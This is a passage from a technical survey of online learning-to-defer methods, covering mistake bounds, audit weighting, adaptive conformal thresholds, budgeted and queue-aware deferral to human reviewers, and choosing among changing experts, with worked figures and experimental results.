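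Some problems are much easier. Suppose there are infinitely many kinds of apple and only one is bad. The learner can taste everything until it finds the bad kind, so it makes only one mistake. If only one kind is good, tasting everything can mean a mistake on almost every apple, and the best achievable number of mistakes grows as √T. Raman and colleagues proved that without noise in the labels, the best achievable number is always either constant or grows as √T or T. With noisy labels, it can't grow more slowly than about √T, except in trivial cases.

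*Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2025) showed that, at least without noise, whatever a randomized learner can learn, some deterministic learner can learn too. A learner that can choose the order of its cases, such as a clinic with a backlog, may do better. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami, 2026) found a fourth possible growth rate in this setting, in which mistakes keep increasing but no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases.

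### Separating mistakes from extra reviews

In *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021) studied a problem close to deferral. Their learner either answers a case or abstains, and it sees the correct label only when it abstains. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate rules, each of which answers some cases and abstains on others. Its performance is compared with that of the rule that abstains least often among those that make no mistakes. Gangrade and colleagues count the learner's mistakes separately from the number of times it abstains beyond that rule's total.

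The basic scheme keeps a "version space", the set of rules that have not yet made an observed mistake. It handles each case as follows:

1. Look up what every remaining rule would do.
2. If they all agree, do that.
3. Otherwise, abstain with a small probability p. Use the label to remove every rule that would have given a wrong answer.
4. If the random draw does not call for abstaining, give an answer that one of the remaining rules proposes.

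The random abstentions add at most about pT reviews. A bad rule remains until one of its mistakes coincides with a random abstention, which takes about 1/p mistakes on average. Setting p = T^(−μ), where the operator chooses μ between 0 and 1, therefore gives about T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) extra abstentions. The table shows three choices of μ for 10,000 cases, leaving out constants and the number of rules.

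| μ | Random abstentions | Mistakes | Extra abstentions | Cost at 0.25 per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10% | 10 | 1,000 | 260 |
| 1/2 | 1% | 100 | 100 | 125 |
| 3/4 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 | 1,002.5 |

The omitted constants are large. The full bound on mistakes is 9N ln(2N/δ)/p for N rules and a failure probability of δ. With 600 rules, δ = 5% and p = 10%, the bound is about 545,000 mistakes, so it gives no useful guarantee for a stream of 10,000 cases. For cases drawn from a fixed population, a variant of the scheme replaces the factor N with a logarithm.

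Gangrade and colleagues proved that no learner can improve on these growth rates. Their argument resembles the trap above. Suppose the same input arrives 10,000 times, and the learner can either answer "healthy" or abstain. If "healthy" is always right, every abstention is unnecessary. If it is wrong 1% of the time, the only rule that makes no mistakes is to always abstain.

A learner that abstains only 100 times in the world without errors will do the same in the other world until a review finds an error. With a 1% error rate, the chance that 100 reviews find no error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In that case the learner answers the other 9,900 cases and gets about 99 wrong, so its expected number of mistakes is at least 36. In general, a learner that makes K extra abstentions can miss an error rate of about 1/K, which leads to roughly T/K mistakes. The product of mistakes and extra abstentions therefore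 has to grow at least in proportion to T.

**Experiments.** Gangrade and colleagues tested the variant on two tasks with a list of 600 rules. On CIFAR-10, the correct labels stood in for the expert. On a gas-sensor dataset, the rules used readings from eight sensors, and the expert was a model that used all 16. Every rule made some mistakes, so the researchers removed a rule only when its observed error rate clearly exceeded a tolerance.

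With p = 1/√T, the learner abstained about as often as the most accurate rule on the list, or less often. In streams of 500 cases, its combinations of mistakes and abstentions came close to the best any fixed rule could achieve with full labels and hindsight. These results are encouraging for stable conditions but don't cover drift. The basic scheme suits drift poorly because it never restores a rule it has removed. If conditions change enough, the only rule without a mistake may be the one that defers everything.

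With the costs in the earlier example, where a review costs 0.25, the system should keep a level with 90% accuracy, but the basic scheme would drop it after one observed error.

### Learning without random reviews

In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, Baharav, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2025) allow some errors but cap their rate. A hospital sees patients one by one and can either test each patient, which reveals the true disease status, or predict the status without testing. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong predictions among all patients so far must never exceed a limit α. The hospital tries to use as few tests as possible within this limit.

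The method needs strong assumptions. Patients must arrive independently from a fixed population whose features vary smoothly. The probability of disease must follow a logistic curve, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where the score s is a weighted sum of the features with unknown weights. The best rule with full knowledge must also test some patients, including those with scores close to zero.

The algorithm, SCOUT, estimates the weights from tested patients and uses everyone's features to estimate the mix of patients. It then calculates which range of scores to test in order to stay below α, and widens this range by a safety margin that shrinks as data accumulate. With high probability, SCOUT tests everyone that the fully informed rule would test. The number of extra tests grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors and a start-up period.

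SCOUT doesn't need random reviews of confident cases because it assumes that one logistic curve relates score to disease risk for all patients. Tests on borderline patients are enough to estimate the weights, which then give the risk for everyone else. Relying on a single curve is also SCOUT's main weakness under drift, because if the model became less accurate only on patients with high scores, the tests on borderline patients would not show it.

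The setup is also narrower than ordinary screening. The theory limits the features and weights to keep the score between −1 and 1, so the probability of disease is always between 27% and 73%. Even the fully informed rule is wrong about at least 27% of the patients it doesn't test. To keep errors below 10% of all patients, it has to test at least 63% of them.

Baharav and colleagues tested SCOUT only in simulations, with two or eight features and error-rate limits of 5% or 10%. SCOUT's error rate started far below the limit and rose toward it without exceeding it. The fully informed rule often went slightly over, because it meets the limit only on average.

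In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025) assume that each class occupies a convex region, so any point between labeled examples of a class belongs to that class. Their algorithm answers only inside the areas that labeled examples enclose and calls the expert everywhere else. It therefore never makes a mistake, and its regret grows as (log T)^d, where T is the number of cases and d is the number of dimensions. For 10,000 cases, this factor is about 9 with one dimension, 85 with two and 7,200 with four. The researchers therefore added a version that guesses more freely, and it did better on real question-answering data. Both versions need cases from a stable source, because regret grows in proportion to T for any algorithm if an adversary chooses the cases.

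### Auditing kept cases at random

An operator who doesn't trust such assumptions can send a small random share of the kept cases for review. If the system in the trap example audits 2% of the cases it keeps, the average at the bad level starts at four out of four and falls to 75% after about eight audits, or about 400 kept cases. Keeping those cases adds roughly 60 more to the loss than deferring them all would, but without audits the loss would keep growing indefinitely.

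Auditing 2% of 10,000 kept cases gives about 200 labels. The standard error of the observed error rate e is √(e(1 − e)/200).

| True error rate among kept cases | Standard error | Range that contains 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 points | 2–8% |
| 10% | 2.1 points | 6–14% |
| 25% | 3.1 points | 19–31% |
| 40% | 3.5 points | 33–47% |

This is precise enough to distinguish an error rate of 40% from the break-even rate of 25%. The net cost is also low. If the model errs on 10% of the kept cases, 200 reviews cost 50 and prevent about 20 errors, for a net cost of 30.

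The same audit gives much less precise estimates for parts of the stream. Splitting its 200 labels evenly across ten confidence levels leaves 20 for each, so the standard error at a level with a 40% error rate is 11 percentage points. Rare errors are even harder to detect. If the model misses a cancer in 0.5% of the cases it keeps, there is a 37% chance that 200 audited cases include none of these misses.

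**Weighting the labels.** An operator may want to audit doubtful cases more often than confident ones, but a plain average of the labels would then overrepresent the doubtful cases. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives an example in which reviewers check every case with a score above 0.5 and very few below it. The average outcome is 0.5 across all cases but close to 0.75 among the checked ones.

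The correction is to divide each observed error by the probability qᵢ that the system selected that case:

estimated error rate = (1/n) × Σ over audited cases of errorᵢ/qᵢ,

where n is the number of kept cases. Suppose the system audits 10% of 1,000 doubtful cases and 1% of 9,000 confident ones. Reviewers find 20 errors among the doubtful cases and two among the confident ones. Each doubtful error stands for ten and each confident one for 100, so the estimate is (200 + 200)/10,000, or 4%. A plain average of the 190 or so labels would give almost 12%. The price of weighting is noise, since one more error among the confident cases would raise the estimate by a full point. And if a kept case has no chance of an audit, no weight can make up for the missing label.

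**A stricter test before keeping cases.** The method in *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) starts from the safest setting and relaxes it only when the evidence is strong. Its test keeps a running product, as Choi's test for label shift does. For the break-even error rate of 25%, one suitable version multiplies the product by 1.2 after each correct answer and by 0.4 after each error. If the true error rate is 25% or more, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, compared with the 43% chance of a wrong decision when relying on the average.

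After four correct answers the product is only 2.1, so the system in the trap example would keep deferring. A level with 90% accuracy needs a little over 40 reviews to pass, which costs about 6 more than keeping its cases from the start. The method accepts randomly selected labels if the operator weights them as above, and it can use the model's own risk estimates to reduce noise. But the method assumes a fixed population, so the operator must keep auditing a level after it passes.

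**Audits in production.** *PinSieve* (Gao, Wu et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a vision-language model to screen images and text for low-quality content. Human reviewers see the items that the model escalates, plus a random sample of those it passes. The company records the selection probability for every audit and uses it to estimate how many bad items the model misses. After this model replaced an older one, the share of items passed without review rose from 20.5% to 42.0%, while the estimated miss rate fell slightly.

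Gao and colleagues also replayed six months of data to compare ways of retraining the model each month. They measured the share of bad items that would be missed if the lowest-scoring half of all items passed automatically. This share averaged 21.7% without retraining and 17.7% with retraining on a representative random sample. It fell to 13.3% with a mix that added uncertain and recent cases but kept the share of bad items and the spread of scores close to those in live traffic. The test has no oracle, so the share recovered is unknown.

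In a test on the last month of data, retraining on the model's known errors raised the miss rate to 71.9%, compared with 15.6% for retraining on a random sample. Gao and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the errors that reviewers happen to see, which are not typical of live traffic.

### Moving the threshold after every case

Estimating an error rate from a batch of audits is slow when conditions keep changing. An alternative is to adjust the threshold slightly after each label. The best-known method of this kind comes from Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. It produces prediction sets, the lists of candidate labels described earlier, and adjusts their size so that they miss the correct label at a chosen rate α. After case t, it updates a setting a_t by

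a_(t+1) = a_t + γ × (α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise. A higher a_t gives smaller sets. With α = 10% and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers a_t by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels out nine hits, and the miss rate settles at 10%.

Gibbs and Candès proved that this method keeps the long-run miss rate close to the target for any sequence of cases, however conditions change. If a_t starts at 0.10, the miss rate over 10,000 cases is within 1.8 percentage points of the target. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the miss rate can still exceed the target for a while and fall below it later.

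A system with two classes can defer a case whenever the case's prediction set contains both labels, and otherwise answer with the more probable class. When every case is labeled, the update sets the deferral threshold automatically. The target miss rate needs to be chosen carefully because a set with both labels never misses, so all the misses fall among the cases the system answers. If it answers 60% of cases, a miss rate of 10% over all cases means an error rate of about 17% on the cases it answers.

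With labels only for deferred cases, the update fails. Every labeled case has a prediction set containing both classes, so err_t is always 0 and every update raises a_t by 0.0005. After 400 deferrals, a_t has risen from 0.10 to 0.30, whatever the model's accuracy. The sets keep shrinking until the system defers almost no cases and gets no more labels.

**With audits.** Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, repair the update by dividing each step by the probability q_t of seeing the label:

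a_(t+1) = a_t + (γ/q_t) × (α − err_t) if the label arrives, and a_(t+1) = a_t if it does not.

q_t is 1 for deferred cases and 0.02 for kept cases when 2% of them are audited. Steps from kept cases are therefore 50 times as large but occur one fiftieth as often, so on average the setting moves as it would with full labels.

With γ = 0.005, one audited error would lower a_t by 0.225, a step large enough to make the system defer everything for a while. Reducing γ to 0.0001 brings the step back down to 0.0045, but the system then adapts more slowly. By the same kind of bound as before, the average miss rate comes within 1.8 points of the target after about 500,000 cases instead of 10,000.

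Zhao and colleagues found a similar tension when they predicted Amazon's stock price and revealed only 10% of the true prices. Large steps produced very wide prediction intervals, while small and medium steps produced narrow ones that contained the price close to the intended 90% of the time. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) presents a related update that can also use prior knowledge.

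Many other methods for partial feedback don't fit deferral, because they learn from the system's own answers. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026), for instance, covers the case where the correct label becomes known whenever the prediction set contains it.

**Choosing among fixed thresholds.** *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that either outputs a prediction set or asks for the correct label in each case, never both. It asks at random with probability T^(−1/3), where T is the number of cases, so it asks 4.6% of the time for 10,000 cases. From each label, the system calculates how every threshold on a fixed list would have performed, including those it didn't use. It updates each threshold's score with this result, weighted by the inverse of the probability of asking,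 and chooses thresholds with high scores more often.

The regret against the best fixed threshold grows as T^(2/3), and no algorithm can make it grow more slowly in this setting. For 10,000 cases, T^(2/3) is 464, while the corresponding figure for Gangrade and colleagues is 100. Their scheme can discard a rule after a single mistake because its regret is measured against a rule that makes none. When even the best threshold makes errors, the learner has to estimate error rates, which takes more labels.

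The guarantee is weak for short streams. With 32 thresholds and 10,000 cases, the share of cases in which the system outputs a set containing the correct label can be 22 percentage points below the nominal level. With a million cases, the gap is at most 5 points.

The method performed better in experiments than this bound suggests. Skalse and colleagues trained a classifier to sort prompts for language models into one safe and 13 unsafe categories. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on adversarial rewrites, which express potentially harmful requests in different ways. The method used labels for only about 5% of prompts, and its prediction sets had to be somewhat larger to contain the correct category as often as those of Gibbs and Candès's method, which used every label.

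The method picks its queries at random instead of sending the hardest cases to the expert, so it is still not a complete deferral rule. A working system would defer doubtful cases and audit a few confident predictions, and the same reviewers would handle both. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), every deferred case joins a queue, and its label arrives only after the expert has dealt with it.

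## Learning with limited expert time (from 2024)

The calculations so far apply a fixed penalty to each review, as if an expert were always available. Real reviewers have limited hours, so reviewing one case can delay others. Each deferral determines who answers, provides a label to learn from, and adds to the experts' workload. A system that considers only the current decision may stop learning too early, while one that keeps deferring to collect labels can delay cases that need an expert more.

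### A total budget

The simplest limit on expert time is a fixed total. *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints* (Reid, Sühr and colleagues, 2024) gives the system a budget B for consultations over T cases. Each consultation uses between 0 and 1 unit of the budget, depending on the case, and the model's own answers use none. The system receives feedback on how well its chosen option turned out and, in a second version, also on how the model would have done on the deferred cases. Both versions include feedback on whether the model was right on the cases it keeps, which avoids the problem described in the previous section. This feedback is more realistic for investing, where the return on a decision is eventually known, than for a screening program.

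The method assumes that the expected reward of each option depends on a weighted sum of the case's features. It learns the weights as follows:

1. Choose at random for a short initial period to get rough estimates.
2. For each new case, calculate the highest reward from the model, the highest reward from the human and the lowest consultation cost that the data still plausibly allow.
3. Consult the human if the human's reward, minus the cost multiplied by γ × T/B, is higher than the model's reward.
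4. Update the estimates. Raise γ if the case used more than the average budget per case, B/T, and lower it otherwise.
5. Leave all cases to the model once the budget is nearly gone.

The number γ acts as a penalty on consulting the human. Suppose the budget is 2,500 for 10,000 cases and each consultation uses 1, so the average budget per case is 0.25. A consultation exceeds this average by 0.75 and a case the system keeps falls below it by 0.25, so γ is stable when the system consults the human on about one case in four. The optimistic estimates in step 2 favor options with little data, so the system continues to explore after the random period.

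Reid and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed policy that stays within the budget on average. Regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, provided the budget is larger than about √d × T^(3/4), where T is the number of cases and d is the number of features. With 20 features and 10,000 cases, the minimum budget is roughly 4,500, or enough to consult an expert on 45% of the cases if each consultation uses one unit. This figure is only a guide because the condition leaves out constants, but it suggests that the guarantee is weakest when expert time is most limited.

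To test the method, Reid and colleagues replayed recorded human answers. In one dataset, 396 people had each solved ten knapsack problems, which involve choosing the most valuable set of items that fits a weight limit. The model was a greedy rule that did about as well as the people on average but succeeded on different problems. Each consultation used up budget equal to the time the person had taken. With an unlimited budget, the learned policy clearly beat both the people and the greedy rule. Its regret grew roughly as T^(2/3), faster than the theory predicts, possibly because harder problems produce noisier results. With a half or a quarter of the full budget, regret was much higher, since fewer consultations also mean less data about the people.

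The other dataset contained 145 people's labels for noisy photographs. The policy did worst with a quarter budget and the weaker of two image models. In that setting it needed to consult people as often as possible, but it failed to predict that some of them would take far longer than the median. Information about how the model would have done on deferred cases made little difference in either the simulated or the recorded data.

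*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) is more critical of the approach, arguing that general-purpose bandit algorithms are not designed to minimize the loss of a deferral rule. Its budget covers the expert answers needed for training, so it solves a different problem. A more serious limitation for a system in use is that Reid and colleagues' estimates give old and new cases equal weight, so they would adjust only slowly if the model or the people changed. Reid and colleagues leave continuing change to future work.

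A total budget also doesn't limit how quickly a system requests consultations. The system could request 2,500 in one morning without exceeding its budget, even though the reviewers would need weeks to get through them.

### Review queues in content moderation

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) notes that Facebook had about 60 billion posts a month and 15,000 reviewers in the spring of 2023, or about four million posts a month for each reviewer. Platforms typically handle this volume by setting two fixed thresholds on predicted harm, as in the mammography simulation, and sending reviewers only the posts that fall between them.

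Lykouris and Weng split this into separate decisions. When a post arrives, the system classifies it (keeps it online or removes it) and decides whether to admit it to the review queue. When a reviewer becomes free, the system schedules one of the waiting posts. A review reveals the true harm or benefit of a post, but only when the post reaches the front of the queue, so the system's admissions determine how late its labels arrive.

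Two fixed thresholds can waste reviewers' time even if the predictions are right on average. Suppose half of type A posts do harm of 0.1 per hour and the other half bring a benefit of 0.1. Their average harm is zero, so they look borderline and in need of review. Keeping or removing them all without review loses an average of 0.05 per hour. Suppose also that 10% of type B posts do harm of 5 per hour and the other 90% bring a benefit of 1. The system keeps these posts because they are beneficial on average, but the harmful ones cause an average loss of 0.5 per hour across all type B posts. Reviewing a type B post therefore avoids ten times as much loss on average as reviewing a type A post, even though type A is closer to the borderline.

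Fixed thresholds also don't change with the reviewers' workload. Lykouris and Weng's rule, BACID, multiplies the loss that a review would avoid over a post's lifetime by a weight, and admits the post if the result exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. As a queue grows, a post must therefore have a larger avoidable loss to join it. A free reviewer takes a post from the type with the most posts waiting, adjusted for how hard each type is to review.

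If posts attract views for at most ℓ periods and there are K types, BACID's average regret per period grows at most as √(K × ℓ), even when arrivals and staffing vary over time. Relying only on the AI or only on reviewers can lead to regret that grows in proportion to ℓ. Lykouris and Weng proved that regret under any deterministic policy must grow at least as fast as √ℓ. Regret is measured against a policy that has the same limited capacity but gets each admitted post reviewed without a wait, so part of it comes from unavoidable queueing and remains however long the system runs.

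**Learning the harm of each type.** In practice, the system has to estimate the harm of each type from earlier reviews. It can use an optimistic estimate of a review's value, which favors types with few labels. But this estimate counts only the benefit to the post under review, and a label also improves the automatic decision for every later post of that type. The system can instead set aside some reviewers for labeling, but this wastes their time when the main queue is long.

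Lykouris and Weng's learning version combines optimism with a second queue for posts whose labels would be most informative. This queue holds at most one post, which reviewers take first. Learning adds a term to the average regret that grows with K × ℓ and shrinks as 1/√T. For platforms with very many types, a further version pools types with similar review times and predicts harm from a post's features.

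In simulations, BACID did substantially better than rules that ignored congestion, even when those rules adapted to changing arrivals and staffing. The version with the second queue also did better than a version that used only optimism.

### A threshold that depends on the queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* studies a simpler system with one queue and a fixed language model, which allows a sharper analysis. For each question, the language model generates 20 answers. The system picks the most common one and uses the share of answers that agree with it as a confidence level. If 12 of the 20 agree, the level is 60%. Questions with no readable answer get their own level, making 21 in total, and the system has to learn how often the model is right at each of them.

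A wrong answer from the model costs c_e and a review costs c_exp. Every case in the queue also costs c_hold for each round that it waits. The best policy defers a case at level j when

c_e × (1 − h_j) > M_t(b),

where h_j is the model's accuracy at that level and b is the number of cases already waiting. The right side, M_t(b), is the full cost of one more deferral in round t. It includes the fee for the review and the expected extra waiting, both for this case and for later ones. Dividing by c_e gives an accuracy threshold of 1 − M_t(b)/c_e, below which the system should defer.

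The threshold is highest in the last round with an empty queue, because then nobody else has to wait. If the experts complete a review in each round with probability μ, the new case waits for (1 − μ)/μ rounds on average, so the highest possible threshold is

τ = 1 − [c_exp + c_hold × (1 − μ)/μ] / c_e.

Suppose the error cost is 1, the review cost is 0.25 and the holding cost is 0.03 per round. With immediate service, the service rate μ is 1 and the threshold is 0.75, as in the earlier trap example. If μ is 0.35, the average wait is 1.86 rounds, which adds 0.056 to the review cost and lowers the threshold to about 0.694.

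Each case already waiting adds another 1/0.35 = 2.86 rounds to the wait, which lowers the last round's threshold by 0.086. That threshold is 0.609 with one case waiting, 0.523 with two and 0.094 with seven. If the model is right 60% of the time at some level, the system should defer a case at that level when one other is waiting but keep it when two are. In earlier rounds the thresholds are the same or lower, because a newly deferred case can also delay cases that arrive later.

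### Why the learner assumes the worst

The accuracies h_j are unknown at first, and a learner that relies on the plain average could fall into the trap described in the previous section. The proposed method, KL-PBD, instead uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews. After N reviews with an observed accuracy a, this is the smallest value q for which

N × [a log(a/q) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − q))] ≤ log T + log log T.

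The Kullback–Leibler divergence in brackets measures how strongly each review counts against an accuracy of q. Before the first review, the method sets the accuracy estimate to zero. It then calculates M_t(b) and the threshold as if the pessimistic estimates were true, and recalculates both as labels arrive.

For 100,000 rounds, the right side of the inequality is about 14. Four correct answers out of four give an estimate of only 3%, so the system continues to defer. With immediate service, the estimate would pass the threshold of 0.75 after 49 correct answers in a row. A level with 90% accuracy needs about 190 reviews. Each review costs 0.15 more than keeping the case would, for a total extra cost of about 29.

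Pessimism about the model's accuracy can reduce deferrals. A system that underestimates this accuracy also overestimates how many later cases will need review, so it assigns a higher value to a short queue. It may then let the model decide a case that the oracle rule would defer. The regret analysis has to account for these missed deferrals as well as for unnecessary reviews.

Late labels do limited harm because the queue's maximum length, eight in the main experiments, caps how many deferred cases can be without a label at any time. The terms that delay adds to the regret bounds therefore grow with the queue's capacity but only logarithmically with T.

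A less cautious variant, KL-PBD+, replaces the right side of the inequality with log(O/N), where O is the number of cases seen at that level. After 1,000 cases and 100 reviews, the right side is 2.3 instead of 14, so the system trusts a good level much sooner.

### How quickly regret grows

The comparison rule for regret here is an oracle that knows every accuracy and has the same queue. If each accuracy is at least γ away from every threshold that it does not exactly equal, KL-PBD's regret grows at most as

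K × log T / γ,

where K is the number of levels. Without this condition, the worst case grows as √(K × T), apart from logarithmic factors. When the number of rounds rises from 10,000 to a million, log T grows by half, while √T becomes ten times as large.

Both rates are essentially the best possible. Any method that does well for all possible accuracies must have a regret of at least about

c_e × log T × Σ (h_j − τ̄)/kl(h_j, τ̄)

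in the long run. Here kl is the divergence defined above, and τ̄ is the oracle's threshold for an empty queue with many rounds still to go. The sum covers only levels with an accuracy above τ̄. Below it, the oracle also defers when the queue is empty, so the learner gets those labels without extra cost. For a single level with 90% accuracy and immediate service, the bound comes to 2.07 × log T, or about 24 for 100,000 rounds, compared with the figure of 29 for KL-PBD. The ratio of the two approaches 1 as T grows. A separate lower bound shows that no method can improve on √(K × T) in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

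Regret is highest when accuracies are close to the threshold, but not extremely close. In a simulation with ten levels, immediate service and a threshold of 0.5, the researchers placed each accuracy at the same distance above or below the threshold. Over 200,000 rounds, regret was 250 with a distance of 0.0025, about 1,600 with 0.019 and 235 with 0.15. At the smallest distance, the learner never identifies which levels to keep, but its mistakes add very little regret. Each mistake adds much more at the largest distance, but the learner needs only a few hundred reviews to stop making it.

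### Experiments with language models

The main experiments used two models, Qwen3-4B and the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, on three sets of questions: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems), NuminaMath (competition mathematics problems) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice questions from medical exams). A question arrived in every round, and the experts completed a review in 35% of the rounds in which any reviews were waiting. The costs were the same as in the threshold example. The table shows the regret after 100,000 rounds, averaged over 100 runs.

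| Test | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Plain average | Raw confidence | Share recovered by KL-PBD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 | 86% |
| GSM8K, 0.6B | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 | 36% |
| NuminaMath, 4B | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 | 53% |
| NuminaMath, 0.6B | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 | 70% |
| MedMCQA, 4B | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 | 98% |
| MedMCQA, 0.6B | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 | 95% |

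The raw-confidence rule accounts for the queue, but it treats 60% confidence as 60% accuracy and never updates that assumption. It can therefore serve as the static rule when calculating the share recovered in the last column. All costs in this calculation include the reviews the learner used for learning.

On MedMCQA, trusting raw confidence led to 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+. Confidence was a weak predictor of accuracy there. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the 4B model was right only 79% of the time and the 0.6B model 68%, and when fewer agreed, accuracy barely changed with confidence. On the mathematics sets, confidence was much more informative, and the raw-confidence rule had lower regret than KL-PBD in two of the four tests. KL-PBD's share recovered was −97% and −83% in those two tests, so the losses from learning exceeded the gains. KL-PBD+ did better than raw confidence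 in all four, but by much less than on MedMCQA.

How long the system runs also matters. After 10,000 rounds, KL-PBD+ had higher regret than the raw-confidence rule in three of the four mathematics tests. From 10,000 to 100,000 rounds, the raw-confidence rule's regret grew about tenfold, while the regret of the two KL-PBD methods grew by a factor of only 1.6 to 4.4. An operator may therefore do better without learning if confidence is well calibrated and the stream is short.

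The plain-average rule makes the same calculation as KL-PBD but without the pessimism. Its regret varied enormously between runs, from 11 to 10,658 on NuminaMath with a third model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. In all nine combinations of models and questions, runs with fewer deferrals tended to have more regret. This would be expected if lucky early answers had led the rule to stop deferring, and so to stop getting expert labels.

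**Effect of ignoring the queue.** The researchers also tested a version of KL-PBD+ that counts only the review fee and ignores the backlog. On MedMCQA with the 4B model and 50,000 rounds, both versions had a regret of 42 when service was immediate. At a service rate of 0.35, regret was 39 for KL-PBD+ and 3,074 for the version that ignored the queue. At 0.2, the figures were 36 and 8,605. Because the same 4B model was right about 95% of the time on GSM8K, few cases there needed review, and ignoring the queue only doubled regret.

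Congestion also slows learning. In a simulation with made-up accuracies, raising the holding cost from 0.005 to 0.5 reduced the share of deferred cases from 50% to 23%. Completed reviews fell from about 25,000 to 11,000, and the share of correct final answers fell from 91% to 81%.

### What happens under drift

The theory and the experiments assume that experts are always right and that cases are independent and identically distributed. The questions came from a fixed collection, with repeats, so no test included drift. The high shares recovered on MedMCQA therefore show that KL-PBD+ can correct confidence estimates that were wrong from the start, but not that it can track accuracy that changes later.

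Once KL-PBD's pessimistic estimate for a level is above the highest threshold, KL-PBD gets no more labels at that level and cannot detect such a change. KL-PBD+ does somewhat better because log(O/N) continues to rise as unlabeled cases arrive, which slowly lowers the estimate until the system sends another case for review. But with an observed accuracy of 90% and immediate service, it would send only about ten cases for review between the 11,000th and the 26,000th at that level, or one in 1,500.

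If accuracy dropped to 60% during that time, the system would keep a few thousand cases on average before a review caught a wrong answer, which would then prompt many more reviews. Auditing a random 2% of the kept cases would catch an error after about 125 kept cases. If experts review 35 of every 100 cases and the system keeps the other 65, the audits would take up only 1.3 of those 35 reviews. Adding random audits to KL-PBD+ therefore looks worthwhile, although it would lose the logarithmic regret bound because the number of audits grows in proportion to T.

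Drift can also create more work than the experts can handle. Suppose they can review 20 cases an hour, and a less reliable model raises the number that need review from 15 to 25. The queue then grows by five cases an hour for as long as the drift lasts. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) analyzes this combination of drift and congestion. One of its policies lets the backlog grow while the model is unreliable. Beyond a certain point, however, no policy can meet the safety standard without an endlessly growing queue. The operator then needs more reviewers, fewer incoming cases or a better model, because adjusting the threshold can only trade errors for delays.

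### Evidence from working systems

Companies that run review teams have described the problem but published little evidence on these solutions. In a conference poster, Feedzai (2022), which makes fraud-detection software, argued that standard learning to defer cannot keep up with changing data because retraining requires a human prediction for every training case. Feedzai also warned that a new way of assigning cases may change how reviewers behave. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* describes a method that keeps experts' workloads within limits, but the method estimates their errors from past data and does not learn during use.

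As of December 2026, no moderation or fraud-review operation appears to have published a test of a rule that both learns from its reviews and responds to its queue. Replaying old logs would be a natural start, since they would contain real arrival times and staffing levels, which the simulations replace with simple random draws. The logs would need to include random audits to show what a new rule would have gained by deferring cases that the old one kept.

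## Choosing among experts who come and go (2026)

Most of the methods so far send deferred cases to one expert, or to a team whose members they treat as equally good. Real systems often have several experts to choose from, and the list keeps changing. A radiologist goes on leave, a colleague with different strengths takes over, or a supplier withdraws a model. The system also sees only the consulted expert's answer, so its information about an expert becomes outdated while that expert is away or rarely chosen.

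Three methods published in 2026 aim to keep the choice of expert up to date. The simplest tries experts at random. Another infers what an unconsulted expert would have answered, and a third learns to correct experts' answers before choosing which expert to consult.

### Trying experts at random

Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, extend the idea of treating "defer" as an extra class. With n classes and n_e experts, the system has N = n + n_e options. Each option has its own weights, and its score on a case is a weighted sum of the case's features. The system handles each case as follows:

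1. Look up which experts are available. Average the weights of all classes and available experts, and subtract this average from each of them. This projection makes the available scores sum to zero without changing their order.
2. With probability 1 − γ, choose the option with the highest score. Otherwise, choose at random among all available options.
3. Observe whether the chosen answer was right, and add the fee if it came from an expert.
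4. Estimate the loss by dividing the observed result by the probability of having made that choice.
5. Calculate how the estimated loss changes with the weights, and apply the same projection to this gradient. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If they now exceed a preset total size B, scale them down.

Suppose there are four classes and two available experts, and γ is 12%. The random draws give each of the six options a 2% probability, and the top option has 90% in total. If a random draw selects an expert who is not the top option and that expert answers correctly, the update raises the expert's score with a weight of about 1/0.02 = 50, or slightly less because of the fee. If the expert was the top option, the weight is only about 1.1. The large weight makes up for the cases on which the system did not consult the expert.

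An absent expert's weights do not change, apart from any overall scaling. A returning expert's score therefore reflects results from before the absence until new consultations correct it.

The random draws are a problem in medicine because they can select a class as well as an expert. In the example, two thirds of them would make the system issue an arbitrary diagnosis. At the exploration rate Dang and colleagues used in their experiments, about 6% of the first 100,000 cases are decided by random draws. An operator who already has a trained model could treat its answer as a single option and draw only between the model and the experts.

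**Regret.** The comparison rule is the best fixed set of weights in hindsight, limited on each case to whoever is available. The revised version of the paper gives a bound on expected regret that grows as

(B × N^(3/2) × ρ + 1) × T^(2/3),

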